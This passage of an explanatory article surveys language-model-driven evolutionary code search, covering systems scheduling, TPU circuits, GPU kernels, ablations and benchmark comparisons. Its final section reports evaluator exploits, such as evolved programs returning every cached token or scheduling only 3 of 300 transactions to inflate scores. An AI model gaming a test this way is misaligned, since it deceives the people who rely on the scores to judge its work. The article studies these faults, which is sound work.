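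The first problem concerns spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that cost 60–90% less than ordinary ones but can disappear at any moment. Each interruption delays the job while it moves to another machine. The best published rule keeps a job progressing at an even pace and uses any available spot instance if the job falls behind, so it can waste time on a series of machines that disappear almost immediately. The evolved rule tracks how stable spot instances have been recently and waits if they look unreliable and the deadline is far enough away.

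The evaluator rejected any rule that missed a deadline. It used 30% of the recorded traces during the search, and Cheng and colleagues reported the final gain on the full set. The full set apparently includes that 30%, so the test was not fully held out.

The fivefold speedup was on a problem inside large language models. Some of these models consist of many parts called experts, spread over many processors, and each piece of text uses only a few experts. Popular experts overload their processors, so the system has to keep rearranging them. The evolved program sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag. With loads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and three processors, it deals the first three from left to right and the next three from right to left, so the processors get 6 + 1, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3, a load of 7 each.

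The AI lab's code already used this zigzag. Since the lab had never published it, Cheng and colleagues think that the language models had probably not seen it, which would make the rediscovery independent. The evolved version took 3.7 milliseconds and the lab's took 19.6. (The paper's summary table gives the speedup as twofold, but these times support the larger figure.)

In other cases, the model may have reproduced a known answer. For ordering database transactions as they arrive, the search started from random schedules and ended with the best published algorithm, which two of the researchers had helped to invent. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the paper describing that algorithm was in the model's training data. The search also found a better algorithm for ordering transactions known in advance, but that gain is less certain because researchers later found a fault in an evaluator for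 this task.

Different students ran these studies with different settings, so Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed up with a more uniform test in *Let the Barbarians In*. It covered ten tasks, nine of them from the first study. They tried three open-source search systems, each with two language models, and ran every combination three times with 100 rounds per run.

On eight of the ten tasks, at least one of the six combinations beat the human method on average. The exceptions were copying data between clouds and coordinating a team of language model agents. But choosing the best of six combinations afterwards overstates how well the method works. On the spot-instance problem, four of the six did worse on average than the published rule, so someone who picked one combination in advance and ran it once could easily have concluded that the search didn't work.

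Cheng and colleagues also describe which problems suit the method. The code that the search changes should be small and separate from the rest of the system, as in a scheduler or a load balancer. A protocol that keeps many machines in agreement is a poor candidate, because changing one part may require matching changes to messages and failure handling elsewhere. The evaluator must also be able to check whether a new program still does the same job. This is easy for a load balancer, since any copy of a service can answer a request, but if the search can rewrite a database query freely, no general procedure can decide whether the new version always returns the same data.

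Other problems can be too expensive, such as those where each evaluation takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars. The researchers also expect little benefit where an existing solver, such as one for integer linear programming, can handle the problem directly. Borg's scoring function fits their description well because it is a few lines long, it can't produce an invalid assignment, and a simulator can score it.

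### Storage and caches

*How our Gemini-powered coding agent is scaling impact across fields*, published by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team in May 2026, reports two more improvements to Google's computing systems. The first is in Spanner, a large Google database. Spanner writes new data to fresh files and later merges them into bigger ones, a process called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data. If storing 1 GB eventually leads to 10 GB of writing, the write amplification is 10. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for compaction and lowered this ratio by 20%, which would avoid 2 GB of writing in the example. Merging less often also reduces writing, but then a read may have to search more files. Google gives no figure for the effect on reads, so outsiders can't tell whether the change slowed them.

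The second improvement concerns caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. When a cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to remove. Google says AlphaEvolve found more efficient policies in two days, where earlier work had taken people months, but doesn't say how much more efficient they are.

*ArchAgent v2* (2026) gives figures for what may be related work, an earlier system called ArchAgent that used AlphaEvolve to evolve cache policies in ChampSim, a processor simulator. Each policy could use at most 48 KB for its own bookkeeping. Within a month, the search found policies that let the simulated processor run 0.9% more instructions per clock cycle than the best existing policies did on SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs for which people had already optimized heavily. On public recordings of Google's own workloads, running on several processor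 cores, the gain was more than 5.3%. Both figures come from the simulator, so they don't show how much faster a real chip would be.

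## What did it improve in chips and the code that runs on them?

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to change a circuit inside its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and some of the code that runs on the chip. Google designed the TPU for training and running AI models, and much of its work is matrix multiplication. So far, performance gains have been published only for the code.

### How a description becomes a chip

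Engineers describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like program code. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what the circuit stores and computes at each tick of its clock. A synthesis tool turns the RTL code into a network of logic gates, small circuits that compute operations such as AND and OR. According to *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026), the tool first simplifies the logic and then maps it onto particular gates. Other tools place the gates and route the wires, and a factory then makes the chip.

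Two descriptions of the same function can need different amounts of hardware. Calculating a×b + a×c as written takes two multipliers and an adder, but rewriting it as a×(b + c) removes one multiplier. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meta-RTL* that synthesis tools keep the description's structure when they optimize, so engineers restructure the code by hand. Evolutionary code search can also try such rewrites. Design tools estimate each version's area, power use and speed, so the search can score it without waiting months for fabrication.

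A factory can't patch a finished circuit, so a rewritten design must compute exactly the same function as the original. Testing every input is rarely possible. A multiplier with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion per second. Engineers therefore use equivalence checking, a kind of formal verification in which a tool either proves that two circuit descriptions always give the same output or finds an input on which they differ.

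### A circuit in the TPU

In 2025 Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. They wanted to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it does. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the new version was correct, and Google added it to an upcoming TPU.

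A circuit description can include unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 4-bit numbers is at most 30, which fits in 5 bits. If the description sets aside 8 bits, the top three are always 0, and any gates that handle them are wasted.

Synthesis tools later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues still see value in making the change early in the source code, in a language hardware engineers already read. They don't say how much area or power the change saved.

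In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported a stronger claim in a post for the AlphaEvolve team. They quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. This sounds like more than removing a few spare bits, but the post doesn't say whether it is a different circuit. It also doesn't name the circuit or the chip, give area or power figures, or say whether a synthesis tool would have found the same design. Google introduced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026 and two more in November (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). Dean could have meant any of these or a later chip.

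### Circuits from other groups

Other groups have published more figures, usually for designs with more room for improvement. Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, start from working but unoptimized circuits. A language model edits the description, and each new version must pass random tests and an equivalence check before a commercial tool synthesizes it. The score is

(area / original area) × (power / original power) × (delay / original delay)

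so the original scores 1 and lower is better. On three designs that the researchers had not used to tune the system, it lowered the score by 18–34%. Because the score is a product, cutting area, power and delay by 10% each already lowers it by 27%.

Cuyckens and colleagues also started from a language model's draft of a multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. On average, the system closed 91% of the gap between the draft and a version that experts had optimized by hand, and the best run closed all of it.

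A weak synthesis tool can make a search look better than it is, because the language model gets credit for finding simplifications that the tool misses but a commercial tool would make anyway.

Xiong and colleagues used commercial tools for both synthesis and equivalence checking. They evolved the procedure that searches for better circuits and kept the language model that rewrites the circuits fixed. They tested the winning procedure on ten designs that they had not used to evolve it. Its circuits had 12.6% less total area than those from Dr. RTL, a system with a human-designed search procedure. One large design accounted for about two-thirds of that reduction, and without it the reduction is 6.4%. Three of the ten circuits were larger than Dr. RTL's.

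In *POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026), an evolutionary search aimed mainly at saving power produced the lowest-power version of any method tested for all 40 circuits in a public benchmark. It cut one adder's power from 393 to 195 microwatts. The evidence for correctness is weaker here because candidates are checked only on test inputs written by a language model. Each candidate must match the original circuit's simulated outputs on those inputs, so one that fails only on other inputs would still pass.

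*RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Huawei, reports a 16-bit floating-point multiplier with 34% less area and 38% less delay than the starting design. These gains required both rewritten code and better synthesis settings. *EvolVE* (Hsin and Deng, 2026) lowered a combined measure of power, performance and area by an average of 17% relative to contest participants' entries. But language models don't reliably write efficient hardware code. The circuits generated by *FormalRTL* (2026), a project that put correctness first, were typically larger and slower than engineers' versions.

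### Choosing the size of a tile

A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. Its speed depends largely on how often it fetches numbers from the chip's large but slow main memory. Kernels therefore use tiling, which means splitting each matrix into rectangular tiles, copying a few into a small, fast memory and reusing them there.

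Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices using square tiles, and the fast memory has to hold one tile from each input and one from the result.

| Tile width | Numbers read from main memory | Numbers held in fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 billion | 3 |
| 64 | 2.1 billion | 12,288 |
| 256 | 537 million | 196,608 |
| 1,024 | 134 million | 3.1 million |

Larger tiles mean fewer reads, but they must fit in the fast memory alongside anything else the kernel needs. They can also waste work when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles. A matrix with 300 rows needs two tiles of 256 rows, and 212 of those 512 rows are empty. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices as well as on the chip.

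Engineers can search for the best tiles for each shape, but they have to repeat the search whenever the shape changes. They can also write a heuristic that chooses the tiles from the shape, but writing one takes a lot of expert work. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve such a heuristic for an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models.

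The evaluation used realistic input shapes collected from people who used the kernel. Half of the shapes were used to score candidates during the search, and the other half were held out to test whether the heuristic generalized. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs rather than in a simulator. The search could change only the tile sizes, not the arithmetic, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel down but not change what it computed.

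The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put it into production. The search took days, whereas this kind of tuning had taken engineers several months. Novikov and colleagues don't report the speed-up on the held-out shapes separately.

Making the kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because training involves much more than this kernel. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. A 1% saving overall then implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

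### An attention kernel

AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the step where a language model calculates how much each part of a text matters to every other part. For a text of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), a simple program would store a table of about a billion weights. FlashAttention, a widely used method, avoids storing the whole table by processing it in tiles.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the low-level code that a compiler had produced for a FlashAttention kernel on graphics processors (GPUs). A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a chip, and its output isn't meant for people to edit. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs 15% faster. Both figures are for one configuration of one heavily used model.

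This search could have changed the result of the calculation, so the evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. Random tests can't establish that code is correct for all possible inputs, so human experts confirmed this for the final version.

### Evolved kernels elsewhere

NVIDIA let a coding agent work without human help for seven days on attention kernels for its B200 GPU. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *AVO* that the agent tried more than 500 directions and saved 40 successive versions. The best was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the latest version of an open-source attention kernel. Experts had spent months on both. The agent could read the FlashAttention-4 source code, so it built on that work.

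Its most valuable change removed a check on whether the kernel needed to rescale its running total, as it sometimes does while working through a text. An earlier version made this check at each step and skipped the rescaling when it wasn't needed. But the check made parallel threads wait for one another, and the waiting took longer than the skipped multiplication would have. The new version always multiplies, using 1 when no rescaling is needed. This made the kernel 8.1% faster when every token could attend to every other, but only 1.6% faster when tokens could attend just to earlier ones.

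The search had scored candidates on eight combinations of text length, batch size and attention type. Chen and colleagues later tested the final kernel on 80 combinations, including those eight. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them, by 3% on average, and faster than cuDNN in 68, by 10% on average. In shorter runs on an older GPU, one of the agent's kernels beat the reference version on 60% of workloads and another on only 10.5%.

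Meta reports larger gains from its kernel-writing system. According to its engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026), one advertising model handled over 60% more requests in the same time on NVIDIA GPUs, even though it already used highly optimized kernels, and another trained over 25% faster on Meta's own MTIA chips. These figures are for whole models, so they aren't directly comparable with NVIDIA's figures for single kernels. Meta's models also use many unusual operations that standard libraries don't cover, which may have left more room for improvement.

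For such operations, having any kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the same Meta team, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one platform. Without a kernel for preparing data, Meta may have to do that step on separate servers. For one model, this raised the time within which 99% of requests finished from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

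For Google's TPUs, automated methods still write slower code than experts do. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods, not including AlphaEvolve, on 50 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively small model. The best method, which keeps the three strongest candidates in each round, produced code that ran 1.36 times as fast as the compiler's on average. On the eight tasks with expert-written kernels, its code reached 1.60 times the compiler's speed, while the experts' kernels reached 2.08 times.

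Speed-ups like these are only as reliable as the checks and timing behind them, and searches have gamed some kernel benchmarks.

### Speeding up its own successor

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidates, so a faster kernel for training Gemini speeds up the training of AlphaEvolve's successor. The effect is small, shortening a 100-day training run to 99 days. Reusing the same heuristic for the next model doesn't shorten its run to 98 days, because a further reduction requires another discovery.

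If every new generation of Gemini brought another 1% saving, the 100-day run would take about 90 days after ten generations. Halving the run time would take 69 generations, or more than 34 years at one generation every six months.

For progress to speed itself up, each saving would also have to make the next one easier to find. If 1% faster training made the next search 1% more productive, that search would save 1.01% instead of 1%. The real effect could be even smaller, because developing a model involves much more than the final training run. Even so, a 1% saving on a $100 million training run would be worth $1 million.

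Novikov and colleagues were similarly cautious in 2025. They called the gains "moderate" and said that the feedback took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. They expected more valuable discoveries as people set up more problems with reliable evaluators. In a May 2026 post, they wrote that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, but they gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. They also reported that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than 1%, but it doesn't feed back into the search because Klarna's model doesn't write AlphaEvolve's candidates.

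Faster kernels can also lower the cost of the search itself, because the search runs language models. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports that kernels from its evolutionary search went into SGLang and LMDeploy, two systems for running such models. Better TPU circuits could help too, but much later, because designing a chip often takes years.

The search can also produce training data. Novikov and colleagues suggested training future models to directly produce results that now take a long search. Meta now does something similar, using records of its kernel searches to train smaller models and rewarding them for the measured speed of the kernels they write. Meta says these models find good kernels in fewer steps and that their searches then supply better training data, but it doesn't say how large the improvement is.

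## How much is due to the search, the model and the people?

A FunSearch or AlphaEvolve record depends on the evolutionary loop, the language model that writes the candidates, and the people who set up the problem and read the results. Researchers try to separate their contributions with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse the rest performs.

### Taking FunSearch and AlphaEvolve apart

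Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested several versions of FunSearch on one of the admissible-set problems behind its cap set results. The target was the full-size set of 3,003 patterns for n = 15 and w = 10.

| Version | Runs that found the full set, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch, with Google's Codey model | 2 |
| One earlier function in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
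| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 |
| No skeleton: the program outputs the whole ordered list of patterns | 0 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 |

Five runs are too few to conclude much from zero successes, because a version that succeeded 40% of the time would still fail all five about 8% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and it fell especially sharply when the skeleton or the evolution was removed. The sets found with StarCoder were incomplete but still large enough to beat the previous bound on the cap set capacity.

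For the version with random edits, the researchers wrote a list of possible changes by hand. They tried to make the list complete enough to reproduce FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 patterns short. The results were nevertheless better than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection contribute a fair amount even without a language model.

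The model's main contribution was speed. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a critical review of FunSearch, reports that FunSearch's best run started 1,161 patterns short of the target. The run was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it reached the target after about 1.7 million. Random edits took more than a million programs to get within 800 patterns of the target.

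Novikov and colleagues removed five parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time, from the search for matrix multiplication methods:

- evolution, so that the model received the initial program every time;
- the problem-specific context in the prompt;
- the stronger language model, which left only a small one;
- evolution of the whole file, so that only the formula for the optimizer's error could change;
- the evolved instructions.

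Every removal lowered the average score for the same amount of computing. On kissing numbers, the AlphaEvolve team tested only the first two removals, and both again lowered the score. The team ran each version three times and published curves of an averaged score, so it's hard to tell which versions would still have found the method with 48 multiplications.

Both teams compared a system with weakened versions of it. Such comparisons can show that a part matters a lot within a design built around it, but a simpler design without that part might do just as well.

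### Stronger and cheaper models

AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models and FunSearch did not, probably because of what their prompts contained. FunSearch's prompts included only earlier versions of a function and did not describe the problem. Davis points out that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no chance to use that ability with these prompts. AlphaEvolve's prompts can describe the problem, so a model that knows more mathematics can apply it.

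A stronger model isn't always better value, though. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with one that cost about 15 times as much per word of input and 30 times as much per word of output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much overall. A few dollars' worth of calls to the cheap model was enough to beat the published bound.

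On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that mixed in a cheaper model sometimes did better than runs that used only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model's proposals, though worse on average, add variety.

They also varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. Runs with more threads beat the published bound sooner but used more model calls in total. Similarly, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that in AgentDiscover, where a coding agent runs the search, four agents reached good solutions sooner than one, but there was no clear difference when both setups spent the same amount of money.

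### Two baselines without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two designs much simpler than evolutionary code search. The first samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, adds a random few of those that ran successfully to the next prompt, and generates another batch. Neither design favors high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt.

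They compared these designs with the open-source ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method had $20 per problem, the same prompts and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The table shows six of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's 2025 results for reference.

| Problem | Better is | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Repeated batches | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
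| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Avoiding small triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

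Across all nine problems, repeated batches beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five.

The comparison has weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Both baselines used only the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper ones. On the kissing number, all three methods stopped far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert input, so the gap doesn't show which of its parts mattered. Still, a $20 test clearly can't establish what a long search needs.

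The baselines also did well on other kinds of task. With 50 programs per problem, both beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 programming-contest problems. In ten machine learning competitions, repeated batches matched or beat the specialized system AIDE in six, but independent sampling did so in only two. Showing the model earlier programs seems to have helped in the competitions, even without selection.

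The setup often made more difference than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the center. Gideoni and colleagues found that it reached its best known result in all three runs with those hints, and in one of three with a plainer prompt.

The researchers then reformulated one of the nine problems, an "uncertainty inequality" where a smaller bound is better. AlphaEvolve and the three other methods had all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The new formulation allowed a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize, and the three other methods used it to reach 0.3482. This change, made by people, therefore lowered the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the original formulation had.

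### One run, or the best of several

A language model's output is partly random, so a single run can be lucky or unlucky. Reporting the best of several runs favors the method that was run more often, because the best score tends to rise with the number of tries. If two methods are equally good and a team compares the best of ten runs of its own method with one run of its rival's, its own will score higher 10 times out of 11 on average, barring ties.

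Which of two methods gets the best score can depend on how many runs each is given, even when both get the same number. If one method always scores 70, and another scores 100 one time in ten and 60 otherwise, the first wins 90% of single-run comparisons. With 40 runs each, the second has a 98.5% chance of scoring 100 at least once.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found this kind of reversal in practice. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination and the same model, GPT-5 mini, throughout. These are the scores for copying data between clouds, multiplied by 1,000:

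| Strategy | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last with one run and first with 40. The ranking in the last column depends on each strategy's single best run, so even this ranking might change if someone repeated the whole experiment. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's huge lead after 40 runs came from exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

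The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. On the task of placing language models on processors, with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. A study that fixes the number of steps per run in advance may therefore favor one strategy by accident. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for many combinations of runs and steps, which researchers can calculate from the logs of the longest runs.

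Keeping the best of many runs is still fine when the aim is a discovery. FunSearch's 512-point cap set is valid even though 136 of the 140 runs failed to find one. But at that success rate, all five runs in a five-run comparison would fail to find one about 87% of the time.

### Do populations still help?

The largest controlled comparison found no search design that works best everywhere. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 designs on three mathematical problems with four language models, using 3.1 million model outputs. In their baseline, the model is always prompted to change the best program so far. They then added features such as islands and MAP-Elites step by step until they had the full OpenEvolve design.

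The full recipe came last. In repeated resampling of the runs, it beat the baseline on most of the 12 combinations of model and problem only 3% of the time, compared with 91% for the top design. The top design builds on the best program in 80% of rounds and on a random earlier one in the rest. But its lead was not statistically significant after a correction for comparing 30 designs, one of which was likely to look good by chance.

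Gupta and colleagues improved results more dependably by starting 12 runs with different designs and dropping the weakest at three checkpoints until one remained. This gave an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the baseline using the same amount of computing. Choosing one design at random and running it five times gave 82.49%.

The baseline is a simple evolutionary loop with a population of one, so the result is evidence against using islands and archives by default, but not against scoring programs and building on the good ones. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Stronger models might make better use of a varied population, or need it even less.

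A simple search on a small budget can set records. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used a script of about 400 lines, a home computer and $27.72 of calls to Claude Fable 5.1 to improve the best known packings for ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114, by 2.4% to 5.4%. The script keeps only the best program so far and asks the model for a complete replacement each time.

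But the starting program, a standard numerical optimizer, had already beaten all ten records before the loop first called the model, and it accounted for at least three-quarters of the total gain. The old records were also weak. The one for 102 circles had a smaller sum of radii than the one for 101, even though adding a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle packing would have given a larger sum. For 26 and 32 circles, also among the targets, Sander matched or came close to the records but didn't beat them.

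More elaborate instructions can make an agent worse. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a program's score, test the program and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. The agent wrote a program for finding short patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. Smith then preregistered an ablation study, expecting that removing parts of this procedure would not improve the results.

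Smith compared ten versions of the agent, each working for 15 rounds, with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. Seven versions failed to beat the independent attempts. The full procedure did worse than the independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best results came from a minimal prompt with little more than the problem, the scoring interface and the last attempt.

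Even that advantage disappeared on a held-out test with real DNA, where the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. The highest score, 0.882, came from a run on CodeEvolve, an evolutionary system. Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample, select and recombine knowledge already in the model, which evolutionary systems do by design. The comparison covers only one problem and one model, GLM-4.7, and the 0.882 is the best of many programs, so the result doesn't show that evolution is reliably better.

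The best results for giving an agent control of the search come from AgentDiscover. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared it with four other systems on a task where a program has to run in as few processor cycles as possible. All five systems used Claude Opus 5.

| System | Cycles after spending $25 on the model | Cycles after spending $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,098 |
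| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,187 |

CORAL also lets agents run the search, but it did worse here than EvoX, so agent control alone can't explain AgentDiscover's lead. In each of five past contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site, both agent systems beat OpenEvolve and EvoX at the same cost. AgentDiscover's programs would have won all five.

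Each of these results comes from a single run, which makes them less reliable. In a separate set of eleven tasks, the limit was 100 submitted candidates rather than a sum of money. That limit favors AgentDiscover because it can run private experiments before it submits anything.

With 2026 models, evolution is still worth using as a simple loop of proposing, scoring, keeping what works and trying again. The case for a large population with fixed rules for choosing parents is much weaker. Agents may still choose to use such rules, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues haven't analyzed which strategies their agents choose. None of these studies ran a leading 2026 model enough times on each design to settle the question.

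### What people did

A diagram by Novikov and colleagues divides the work neatly: people define "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". In practice, people also contributed a good deal of the "how":

- They chose the problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open mathematical problems in the AlphaEvolve white paper and advised on how to formulate them.
- They wrote the evaluator, the first program and, for FunSearch, the skeleton.
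- They gave hints, such as the Singer difference sets behind the difference-base record.
- They interpreted the output, looked for patterns in it and sometimes started a new search based on what they found.

During a run, the system can test thousands or millions of programs without human help or review. People decide which problem is worth solving and, usually, whether a different formulation would be better.

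Human interpretation of the output helped FunSearch reach its best result. Two runs in five found the full set of 3,003 patterns when the search used a symmetry that people had noticed in an earlier program, but no run found it without that symmetry. Davis gives "99.99% of the credit" for the interpretation to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the FunSearch team and a leading expert on cap sets.

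That seems to give Ellenberg too much credit. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets for n = 12 have this symmetry, but all three that FunSearch found in a series of five runs have it. If FunSearch had picked full-size sets at random, the chance of all three having the symmetry would have been less than one in a million. The search therefore produced something unusual for an expert to notice, although the skeleton may have contributed as much to that as the language model did.

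More broadly, Davis complained that press coverage and Google DeepMind's own statements made FunSearch sound like a language model doing mathematics. People had written everything except one short function, and the model wrote variations on that function without information about its purpose. Davis also asked how many other problems the team had tried and not reported, and expected FunSearch to remain a niche technique.

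The description of FunSearch is accurate, but some of the criticism does not apply to later work. AlphaEvolve's users can tell the model what problem it is working on. Georgiev and colleagues also published their failures. They could cover 67 problems because each took only a few hours to set up.

Those few hours do not include the years of training in which people like Tao learned which problems to try and how to state them, or the work of turning AlphaEvolve's constructions into theorems. Someone without that background might need much longer, or might pose a question that no amount of searching can answer well.

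## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

An evaluator's errors don't cancel out in an evolutionary search, because the search keeps whatever scores well. If an error lowers a good candidate's score, the search drops that candidate and nobody notices. If an error raises a bad candidate's score, the candidate enters the population and appears in later prompts, and the language model copies it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same evaluator exploit, and over a third of the candidates had the score that exploit produced.

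An exploit can start as an ordinary bug. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which tokens a language model keeps in limited memory. Two evolved programs returned every token instead of the permitted number. The evaluator didn't check the number of tokens returned against the limit, so it scored both programs as if they had stayed within it.

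### Missing checks, imperfect scores and luck

In that example, the evaluator didn't check a rule that people knew, because nobody had put it into the code. This kind of omission is often easy to fix once someone notices it.

An evaluator can also apply its rules correctly and still measure something other than the goal. Simulators and small sets of test cases both have this problem. When Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for interruptible cloud machines on a single pattern of interruptions, the rules did worse on other patterns. *Harmony Harness* (2026) gives a more extreme example from software security. One evolved program assumed that every bug was an out-of-bounds read in the code that decodes a particular text format. This assumption was right often enough on the search tasks that the search kept the program, but it could not work in general.

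The third fault is noise. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good and each measurement has a random error of about 1%. The top scorer will appear about 3% better than average, and the search will pick it. Most of that apparent gain would usually disappear if the program were measured again. For this reason, Oved and colleagues remeasured each run's best program on a task where the evaluator drew its workload at random.

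### One transaction out of a hundred

The same task, transaction scheduling, produced one of the clearest exploits. A database has to execute a batch of transactions, and those that need the same data may have to wait for one another. The evolved program chooses the order, and the aim is to finish as early as possible. The benchmark has three workloads of 100 transactions each and calculates

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

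The best programs that Oved and colleagues found in 40 runs of each strategy were:

| Strategy | Total time | Score | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 227 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | about 200 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 46 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. The evaluator accepted these schedules because it only checked whether the returned list was a permutation of the transactions it contained, without comparing the list with the workload. A list with one transaction always passes that check.

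Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended this way, so someone who ran it three times, as is common in this field, would have had only about a 15% chance of seeing the exploit. OpenEvolve's program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which put its score 13% above EvoX's. This is more worrying in one respect, because a 13% gain looks like a normal research result, while a score four times the previous best makes people suspicious.

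With equal spending on tokens, AdaEvolve's best score had been 5.06 times that of independent sampling. When the follow-up by Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

Cheng and colleagues, whose work the benchmark comes from, had argued that systems problems suit this kind of search partly because it is easy to check that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. The missing check here would take about one line, but someone has to think of adding it. The flaw doesn't invalidate their own result for transactions known in advance, a schedule 34% shorter than the best published method's. The program printed in their paper starts with the complete list and only reorders it, so it can't leave anything out.

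### Loopholes in the 67-problem study

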